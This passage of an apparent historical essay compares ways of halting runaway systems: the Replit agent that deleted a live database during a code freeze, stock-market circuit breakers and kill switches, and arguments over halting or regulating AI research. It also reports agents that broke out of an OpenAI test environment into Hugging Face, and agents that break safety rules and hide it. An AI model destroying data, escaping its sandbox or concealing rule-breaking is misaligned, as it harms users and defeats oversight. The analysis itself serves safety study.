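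The code freeze amounted to a dont-disturb constraint written in plain English. Weld and Etzioni's planner cannot add an action to its plan until the action has passed the check. In Lemkin's case, the rule was only part of the language model's input, so it could make a forbidden command less likely but could not block it. The deletion is therefore evidence against enforcing constraints through written instructions, but not against enforcing them with a separate program.

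Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so future development changes do not directly modify live data. This protects the live records whether or not the agent understands or follows its instructions, but it does not protect development work. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze.

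Lemkin did not reject agents after losing the database, although Weld and Etzioni's prediction suggests he would have. He told Fortune that applications built this way were not yet ready for many commercial uses but eventually would be.

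## Automated trading and automatic stops, 1987–2012

Replit's agent could break the code freeze because nothing outside the agent enforced it. American stock exchanges, by contrast, can impose a freeze on every trader and trading program. In 1988, after the crash of October 1987, they adopted circuit breakers that halt trading if share prices fall too far. Regulators and exchanges added other automatic stops after trading programs caused trouble in 2010 and 2012.

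### Selling by formula in October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady. Its report (1988) found that prices had begun to fall the week before because of bad trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for takeovers. These falls set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling", much of it by institutions using portfolio insurance.

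Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting a fund's losses. A computer model calculated what share of the fund should be in stocks at each level of the market, and that share shrank as prices fell. Suppose the share was 70 per cent at today's prices and 50 per cent if prices dropped by a tenth (the percentages are invented). A fund of $1 billion starts with $700 million in stocks. After the drop, the stocks are worth $630 million and the whole fund $930 million, so the fund has to sell $165 million of stocks to bring its holding down to $465 million. If many funds follow similar formulas, their sales push prices down further, which triggers more sales.

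Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the stocks, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York. A few institutions did much of the selling. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other investors expected these sales and tried to sell first.

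The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, were less sure about the cause and concluded that no single factor explained the size of the fall, according to the SEC's chairman (Ruder, 1988). Prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance, so it cannot have been the whole cause. But because so few sellers accounted for so much of the selling, portfolio insurance very probably sped up the fall in the United States.

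The Brady commission recommended circuit breakers, such as coordinated trading halts, for stocks, futures and options together, because it considered them a single market. The Los Angeles Times' *Market Reform Ends Up as Only a Minor Tuneup* explains that, in theory, a halt would give investors time to learn key information and slow the momentum of the fall. In the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, a halt increases *T*, since prices cannot fall while nobody can trade.

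John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed with much of the commission's report but did not endorse more circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis*. In May 1988 a White House working group proposed a halt if the Dow fell by 250 points, then about 12 per cent. Robert Kirby, a member of the Brady commission, thought this was much too late. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*, that he would rather see a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, so that traders would come to regard halts as routine. The exchanges adopted the 250-point rule that October.

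### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, programs were doing much of the trading that people had done by hand in 1987. On the afternoon of 6 May, American share prices were already falling because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

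According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the futures and stock market regulators, the program was designed to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast this made it sell. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in the earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes in this one.

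The first buyers were probably high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. In those few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly buying and reselling. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

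A simplified calculation shows how the program's own sales could cause it to sell more. Suppose that each contract it sells changes hands *k* times among trading firms in the next minute. Those trades add *k* contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09*k* more. If *k* is greater than about 11, each contract the program sells causes it to sell more than one other, and its selling accelerates even if no new investor wants to sell.

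Over 14 seconds from 2.45.13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The market looked busy, but hardly any buyers wanted to keep the contracts. The E-Mini fell 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

At 2.45.28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange, said that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. For less than a thousandth of a second, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell had then widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

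Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is collapsing, so the new orders to buy presumably came from programs and from people already watching the price. The pause probably helped stop the fall, since the fall ended exactly at the pause, though low prices might have attracted buyers without it. FIA, a futures industry association, reported the CFTC staff's finding that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

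The pause did not protect individual shares, which continued to trade elsewhere. At about 2.45, programs at many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Each stop was sensible for the firm that had built it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Staff at these firms then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Meanwhile, orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", token prices that market makers had posted only because a rule required them to always quote one. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

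The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered, because its lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. The Dow was down 9.16 per cent at 2.45–2.47, according to slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010). Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading that late in the day under the rules then in force. By about three o'clock, most shares had returned to ordinary prices.

### The dispute over the cause

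The regulators' report did not name the fund company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). A New York Times account, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), adds that Barclays Capital supplied the widely used program and Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The program therefore worked as instructed, but the instruction was poor because it treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

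The regulators' figures give some support to the view that this program was decisive. Between 2.32 and 2.45, investors other than short-term traders and arbitrageurs sold over 80,000 E-Mini contracts net, while others of the same kind bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, these investors' purchases would have slightly exceeded their sales, if everyone else had behaved the same way.

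But the program sold its other 40,000 contracts after 2.45, mostly while prices were rising, so its selling did not always push the market down. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

Economists have disagreed about the role of high-frequency firms. The exchange's records identify the account behind each trade and whether the buyer or the seller accepted the other's price. They show that these firms bought from the large sellers at first, then after several minutes competed with them for other buyers. The firms therefore seem to have made the fall worse without starting it.

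David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that the trouble had begun earlier. By their measure of one-sided trading, market makers had faced an unusually high risk of losses for at least an hour before the crash, which would explain why they withdrew. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko objected that the measure peaked only after the crash, so it was a poor warning.

In 2015 American authorities identified another possible contributor to the fall when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called "spoofing". He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea does not show how much of the fall he caused.

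### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One morning in 2012 it mistakenly sent out millions of orders and took 45 minutes to stop. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many of an order's shares had already been bought or sold. This left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested it.

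In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

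When the programme started on 1 August, seven servers processed the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the error.

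Knight could have noticed the problem before trading opened at 9.30. From about 8.01 its computers sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

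Knight Capital's staff left the router connected to the market while they looked for the cause. They then undid the latest change, which is often a sensible response to a fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This brought back Power Peg on those servers too, and incoming orders activated it.

Knight spent most of its time trying to understand the fault (*u* in the inequality), although it could have disconnected the router without doing so. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to customers, and Knight had no written guidance on when staff should disconnect it.

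### Limits before the order leaves

The SEC's market access rule of November 2010 already required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and keep a firm within preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but they had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

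Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so even an automatic limit of $500 million would have stopped the router in less than four minutes.

After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual stocks. From 2013 they replaced these with price bands, which prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent.

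These controls act at different points, and Knight's error shows why one cannot replace another.

| Control | What sets it off | What it stops | Likely effect on Knight's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A large fall in a stock index | All trading in shares | None, since Knight was buying about as much as it was selling |
| Price band | A sharp move in one stock | Trades in that stock outside the band | It would have slowed the error in the stocks that moved most |
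| Pre-trade limit | An order that would take a firm past its limit | That firm's further orders | It would have ended the error within minutes |
| Kill switch | A decision by the firm or the exchange | All of one firm's orders | It would have ended the error as soon as somebody used it |

Several American exchanges offered brokers kill switches after Knight's loss, and European Union rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. A kill switch cancels unfilled orders, but it cannot reverse completed trades. It would have helped Knight only if somebody had been willing to use it before finding the cause of the problem.

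### Whether halts work, and the rush to beat them

The prospect of a halt may cause some of the selling the halt is meant to prevent, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading will stop when the market is down 7 per cent, and it is already down 6 per cent. An investor who needs cash that day has a reason to sell at once, even at a poor price, because selling later may be impossible. If many investors reason this way, their selling pushes the market to the threshold.

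The American market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading at 2.36 pm on 27 October 1997, for half an hour. Share prices had risen so much that the new threshold, a fall of 350 points, was less than 5 per cent of the Dow. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The SEC had its economists examine how the halts had affected the speed of price movements. The magnet effect could explain why prices fell faster after the first halt, but so could investors having decided to sell during it.

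Stronger evidence comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days. The second time, prices reached the 7 per cent threshold within a couple of minutes of trading resuming, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

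In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American share prices fell far enough to trigger the 7 per cent halt on four days, but did not reach the next threshold, at 13 per cent, on any of them. A wide gap between thresholds may therefore weaken the magnet effect, although ordinary selling is also less likely to cross a wide gap. Nobody can observe what prices would have done without a halt, so these episodes are not enough to determine whether market-wide halts reduce losses overall.

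Price bands can also cause problems when they pause trading in many securities at once. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Traders had trouble valuing a fund while some of the shares in it were not trading.

### Undoing completed trades

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent above or below the security's price at 2.40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for a penny got it back.

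They could do this because exchanges and reporting systems had recorded the price, the time and both parties to each trade, and the parties had agreed in advance to rules that allowed the cancellation of "clearly erroneous" trades. It also helped that neither the shares nor the money had changed hands by the evening of 6 May, because share trades then took three days to settle. Regulators had shortened that period in the 1990s, according to *10 Years After*, a review of reforms since the 1987 crash. Nobody had comparable records of, or powers over, the computers that Morris's worm reached in 1988.

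The exchanges' power to cancel trades gave firms a reason to stop trading during the crash. Suppose a firm buys a $40 share for $10 and immediately sells it for $30. The purchase price is 75 per cent below the earlier price, so the exchanges cancel the purchase, but the sale price is only 25 per cent below, so the sale stands. The firm now owes a share it doesn't have, and loses $10 if it has to buy one for $40. Firms told the regulators that they weighed this risk, among other things, when deciding whether to keep trading, and many of them withdrew. Nobody could know during the crash which trades would stand, because the exchanges chose the 60 per cent threshold only afterwards.

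CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, called for uniform standards for cancelling trades, set beforehand. The stock exchanges adopted clearer thresholds that year. These worked against Knight in 2012, because most of its mistaken trades were at prices too close to normal to be cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the traders on the other side of the remaining trades kept their gains. Knight needed a rescue by outside investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

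## Calls to halt or regulate research, 2000–2026

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that researchers should give up work on certain technologies before anybody had built them, which he called relinquishment. He considered these technologies too dangerous to build because nobody would be able to stop them or undo their effects. A stock exchange, by contrast, can stop trading and sometimes cancel trades afterwards, because it keeps records and its members have accepted its rules.

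Joy knew how badly large computer systems could fail. As a graduate student, he had written software that grew into the Berkeley version of Unix, the operating system that the Internet worm attacked in 1988.

### Why copying worried Joy more than bombs

Joy's alarm began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Nobody plans this dependence, unlike in Good's 1970 story, where a machine brings it about on purpose. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

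Joy's argument was mainly about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a molecule-sized machine might copy itself, and each copy might make more. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and thought that self-copying programs could at worst disable a network, but that self-replication in the physical world could do far more damage. He quoted Eric Drexler's warning that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days.

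Joy also thought that far more people would be able to cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons required rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but he expected that a small group would eventually need only knowledge to misuse robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which companies were developing for profit.

That claim is more plausible for microbes than for robots. A microbe gets what it needs to multiply from its host, while a robot that builds robots needs metal, power and probably a factory. Joy also expected nanotechnology to advance faster than it did. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was likely within 20 years, but nobody had made a general-purpose one by 2020.

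Drexler had proposed a sort of artificial immune system that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He compared such shields to Reagan's missile defence and concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy's model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. The government had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, so its own research would have armed its enemies. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy also described a failed attempt at control, the Baruch Plan of 1946. It grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan.

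Joy reasoned that checking whether everyone had stopped would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because the forbidden work would look more like permitted work. A nuclear test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory making a dangerous virus may look much like one making a vaccine. He therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, both on computer networks and at physical sites. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets in return for new legal protection of their inventions. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

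The history of biological weapons gives little support to this part of the plan. The 1972 convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The precedent shows that a country can decide to stop, but not that it can find out whether its rivals have stopped.

Joy did not specify which experiments should end either. He wrote that people would understand what to relinquish if they could first agree as a species on what they wanted. Such agreement would be difficult to reach before inspections began.

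### Lost benefits and narrower bans

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger, and wrote in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. They disagreed about how much research to give up. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the methods. He doubted that a ban on a whole field could work. Nanotechnology, for example, came from engineers in many industries making things smaller, so there was no single programme to close. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and others who ignored it.

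Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, did not believe that anyone could choose the right technologies to forgo. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people cannot even tell whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly judge an invention in advance. This is a reasonable objection to banning entire fields, but banning one dangerous feature takes much less foresight. Governments removed lead from petrol, for example, without first deciding whether cars were good on balance.

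Kurzweil favoured bans of this narrower kind, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, asking nanotechnologists not to develop devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also recommended the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which devices do not carry the instructions for copying themselves and have to get them from a secure central server. If the operators switch off the server, copying stops.

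This design is safer than the stop packet at Xerox, because a device that receives no instructions cannot copy itself. But Kurzweil acknowledged that the design is impossible in biology, since living things carry their own instructions, so it offers no protection against engineered microbes, for which Joy's argument is most convincing.

Kurzweil took some comfort from the response to computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had developed in response, and he put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. They probably would, but virus defences improved because operators survived repeated outbreaks and learned from each one, and that process would not help if the first outbreak were irreversible.

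### Brakes outside the laboratory

John Seely Brown directed Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where Shoch and Hupp had run their worms. He and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy saw the technology clearly but left out society. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties then greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid reported that in 1974 experts had still expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were in fact about 100.

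Their other main example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against it. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated.

These examples show that a technology can be profitable and feasible and still lose momentum without a general ban. But the pressure built up over years, some of it after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. By the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, a society that takes ten years to notice, understand, decide and act can control only harms that take longer than ten years to become irreversible. The pressure had less effect on governments that wanted bombs, and Joy noted that India and Pakistan had recently joined the nuclear powers.

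Brown and Duguid's technical argument has become much less convincing. They thought it was premature to worry about robots because machines could not learn in any significant way, and wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's abilities. Language models have since acquired much of the linguistic ability that Brown and Duguid thought was remote.

They were more persuasive about the effect of warnings. They thought Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society, had helped prevent these outcomes by alarming people into action. Joy's essay might do the same. That is a good reason to welcome it, but the question of what action to take remains open.

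### Hibbard's regulations and Yudkowsky's challenge

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, looked for an option between banning intelligent machines and leaving them uncontrolled. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he predicted that voters would never agree to ban them because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He thought voters would accept safety rules, as they had for cars and household chemicals.

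Hibbard wanted a rule that such machines must love all humans. He rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He proposed that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use this recognition to reward more intelligent machines, which would learn whatever behaviour made people happy. He warned against rewarding average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

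Critics pointed out that a machine rewarded for smiles might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, called it absurd to suppose that a superintelligent machine would be worse than people at telling a doll from a person. His answer confuses what a machine can recognise with what it is rewarded for. A machine may recognise that a doll is not a person and still make dolls if its reward comes from smiles.

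The 2005 essay contained more practical political proposals. Hibbard called for a broad public movement like those for the environment and consumer safety, because he expected lobbyists to decide the policy if the public took no interest. Under his plan, governments would regulate the machines' values and spread the rules through treaties. They would also fund research to keep regulated projects ahead of illegal ones, and use regulated machines to detect the illegal ones. This last step, like Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it, depends on already having a machine that can be trusted.

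Hibbard's main opponents on regulation also feared superintelligent machines. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit research group whose leading thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard accused the institute of ignoring politics. Yudkowsky challenged him in reply to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met the challenge. Hibbard answered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that he based his case on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation and did not claim to know exactly how to regulate.

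Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in that exchange, since an inspector cannot test a machine for love. But the institute's position also had a gap, because a safe design does not protect anyone from a rival who chooses a different one. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked how anybody would enforce a safe design without a government, unless the institute meant to build the first such machine itself and take over the world before governments could react.

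### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

Most AI researchers had taken no part in these arguments. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Good had wanted a panel of this general kind by 1980. The AAAI panel's members were prominent researchers, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who co-wrote the 1994 safety rules for software agents.

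A panel of AI researchers met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had agreed there in 1975 on safety conditions for experiments that combined the DNA of different species, after voluntarily pausing some of that work. The AI researchers did not propose a pause. In their interim report, from August 2009, they expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, and suggested telling the public why scientists thought such outcomes unlikely.

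The panel nevertheless recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that its likelihood would be easier to study. Samuel and Wiener could both have accepted these recommendations, because neither recommendation depends on how soon a dangerous machine might appear. The panel's confidence about control looks less secure now that the UN's scientific panel has warned of agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide it.

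### Why rival states might not stop

A government might develop a technology it knows is dangerous for fear that another government will develop it first. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong analyzed this problem for AI in 2011. They first compared the advantage of a lead in AI with that of a lead in nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs over 19 years, and America's four-year monopoly did not give it control of the world. If an intelligence explosion made research 50 times faster (an invented figure), a six-month lead would be worth 25 years of ordinary progress, perhaps enough to disarm a rival that had nuclear weapons.

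The winner of a race between states would receive most of the benefit, but an accident could kill everyone. Each state therefore has a reason to take risks that it would not want the others to take. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless states to take the lead, because they would spend the least time on safety.

An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Two states race to build a powerful AI, and winning is worth 100 to each. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 90 per cent of the time. A careful winner has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hasty winner has a 10 per cent chance. A catastrophe harms both states equally. The table gives the average result for state A.

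| What the states do | If a catastrophe costs A 300 | If a catastrophe costs A 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47 | 44 |
| Only A hurries | 62.7 | 35.4 |
| Only B hurries | −17.3 | −44.6 |
| Both hurry | 20 | −10 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 300, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and end up with 20 instead of 47. If the loss is 600, A does better by being careful, but only if B is careful too. States that fear the technology enough can therefore keep an agreement without threats of punishment, if each can see what the other is doing.

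The difficult part is checking what the other side is doing. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, while nuclear weapons need radioactive materials and conspicuous equipment. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. Sanctions might also come too late, because a state that cheated successfully could become strong enough to ignore them. Like Hibbard, they thought that early AI systems might eventually help enforce the rules.

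### A limit that inspectors can count

The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his own writings. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published the kind of specific rule that Yudkowsky had said nobody could name. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposed a treaty that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

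The proposed rule would bar developers from using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train a new model. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would require approval and monitoring, and training with fewer would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations.

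Governments can check compliance with the rule by tracking advanced AI chips, because few companies can produce them and training a leading model takes thousands. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At a realistic 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

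That margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, developers would need only 1/81 as many, and the 16 hidden chips could do in under three weeks what had taken four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable, though it exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, much as Joy had suggested. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

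The draft answers more of the practical questions than its predecessors did.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What triggers a halt | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Researchers in the most dangerous parts of the three fields | A shared judgement that the knowledge is too dangerous | Inspectors, and scientists who report colleagues |
| Kurzweil | Nanotechnologists, through professional ethics | A design that can copy itself in a natural environment | Regulators and law enforcement |
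| Hibbard | Anyone who builds a machine more intelligent than people | Values that do not serve the well-being of all humans | Governments, with help from regulated machines |
| Scher and colleagues | Member states and everyone in them, with pressure on other states | A training run above the limit, or research on a forbidden subject | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies |

Like a circuit breaker, the limit on operations is based on a quantity that is easy to count but only loosely connected with the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. They set the limit low because they do not expect a reliable warning before a developer exceeds the safe size. As a result, developers would have to give up models no larger than some that people already use without disaster.

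The draft also leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it, which would be more invasive. A treaty signed today would do little about models like the ones behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has already trained.

### Stopping alone, and the power of the regulator

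Joy praised a country that had stopped by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and that another developer would catch up a couple of years after a halt by both countries. These estimates support the objection that rivals will not stop, but also imply that an agreement between the two governments would cover almost all of the leading work. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would join first, then recruit other countries and use export controls and sanctions against those that refused. If a state still tried to build a superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

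Enforcement on that scale worries even some people who are concerned about AI. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a libertarian reply to Joy, pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although these are relatively easy to detect. It called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and said that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". The MIRI draft gives some grounds for this fear, because the council in charge would at first consist of the United States and China, which would decide what other countries' scientists may study.

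Scher and colleagues reply that the world is heading for something worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence. This comparison is fair only if the superintelligence obeys, and their main reason for a halt is that nobody knows how to make it do so. The case for accepting such a powerful regulator therefore rests mostly on the risk of extinction. Readers who put that risk well below the 10 per cent that the draft treats as sufficient will conclude that it does not justify giving a regulator so much power.

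Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Their plan for reaching one starts with exchanges of information and other steps to build confidence, as earlier arms control agreements did.

The measures of 2026 have been milder. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published proposals in September. The White House accord that followed the same month is voluntary. In the racing example, a voluntary promise holds if every signatory fears a catastrophe enough and can see that the others are being careful, but a signatory with less fear gains by breaking it.

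## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

After the worm of 1988, Cornell's inquiry concluded that Morris should have run his experiment in an isolated environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in such an environment when about 700 of the AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week after the attack ended.

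Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anybody had worked out whose agents had broken in. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day and describes what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their text.

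### The test and its isolation

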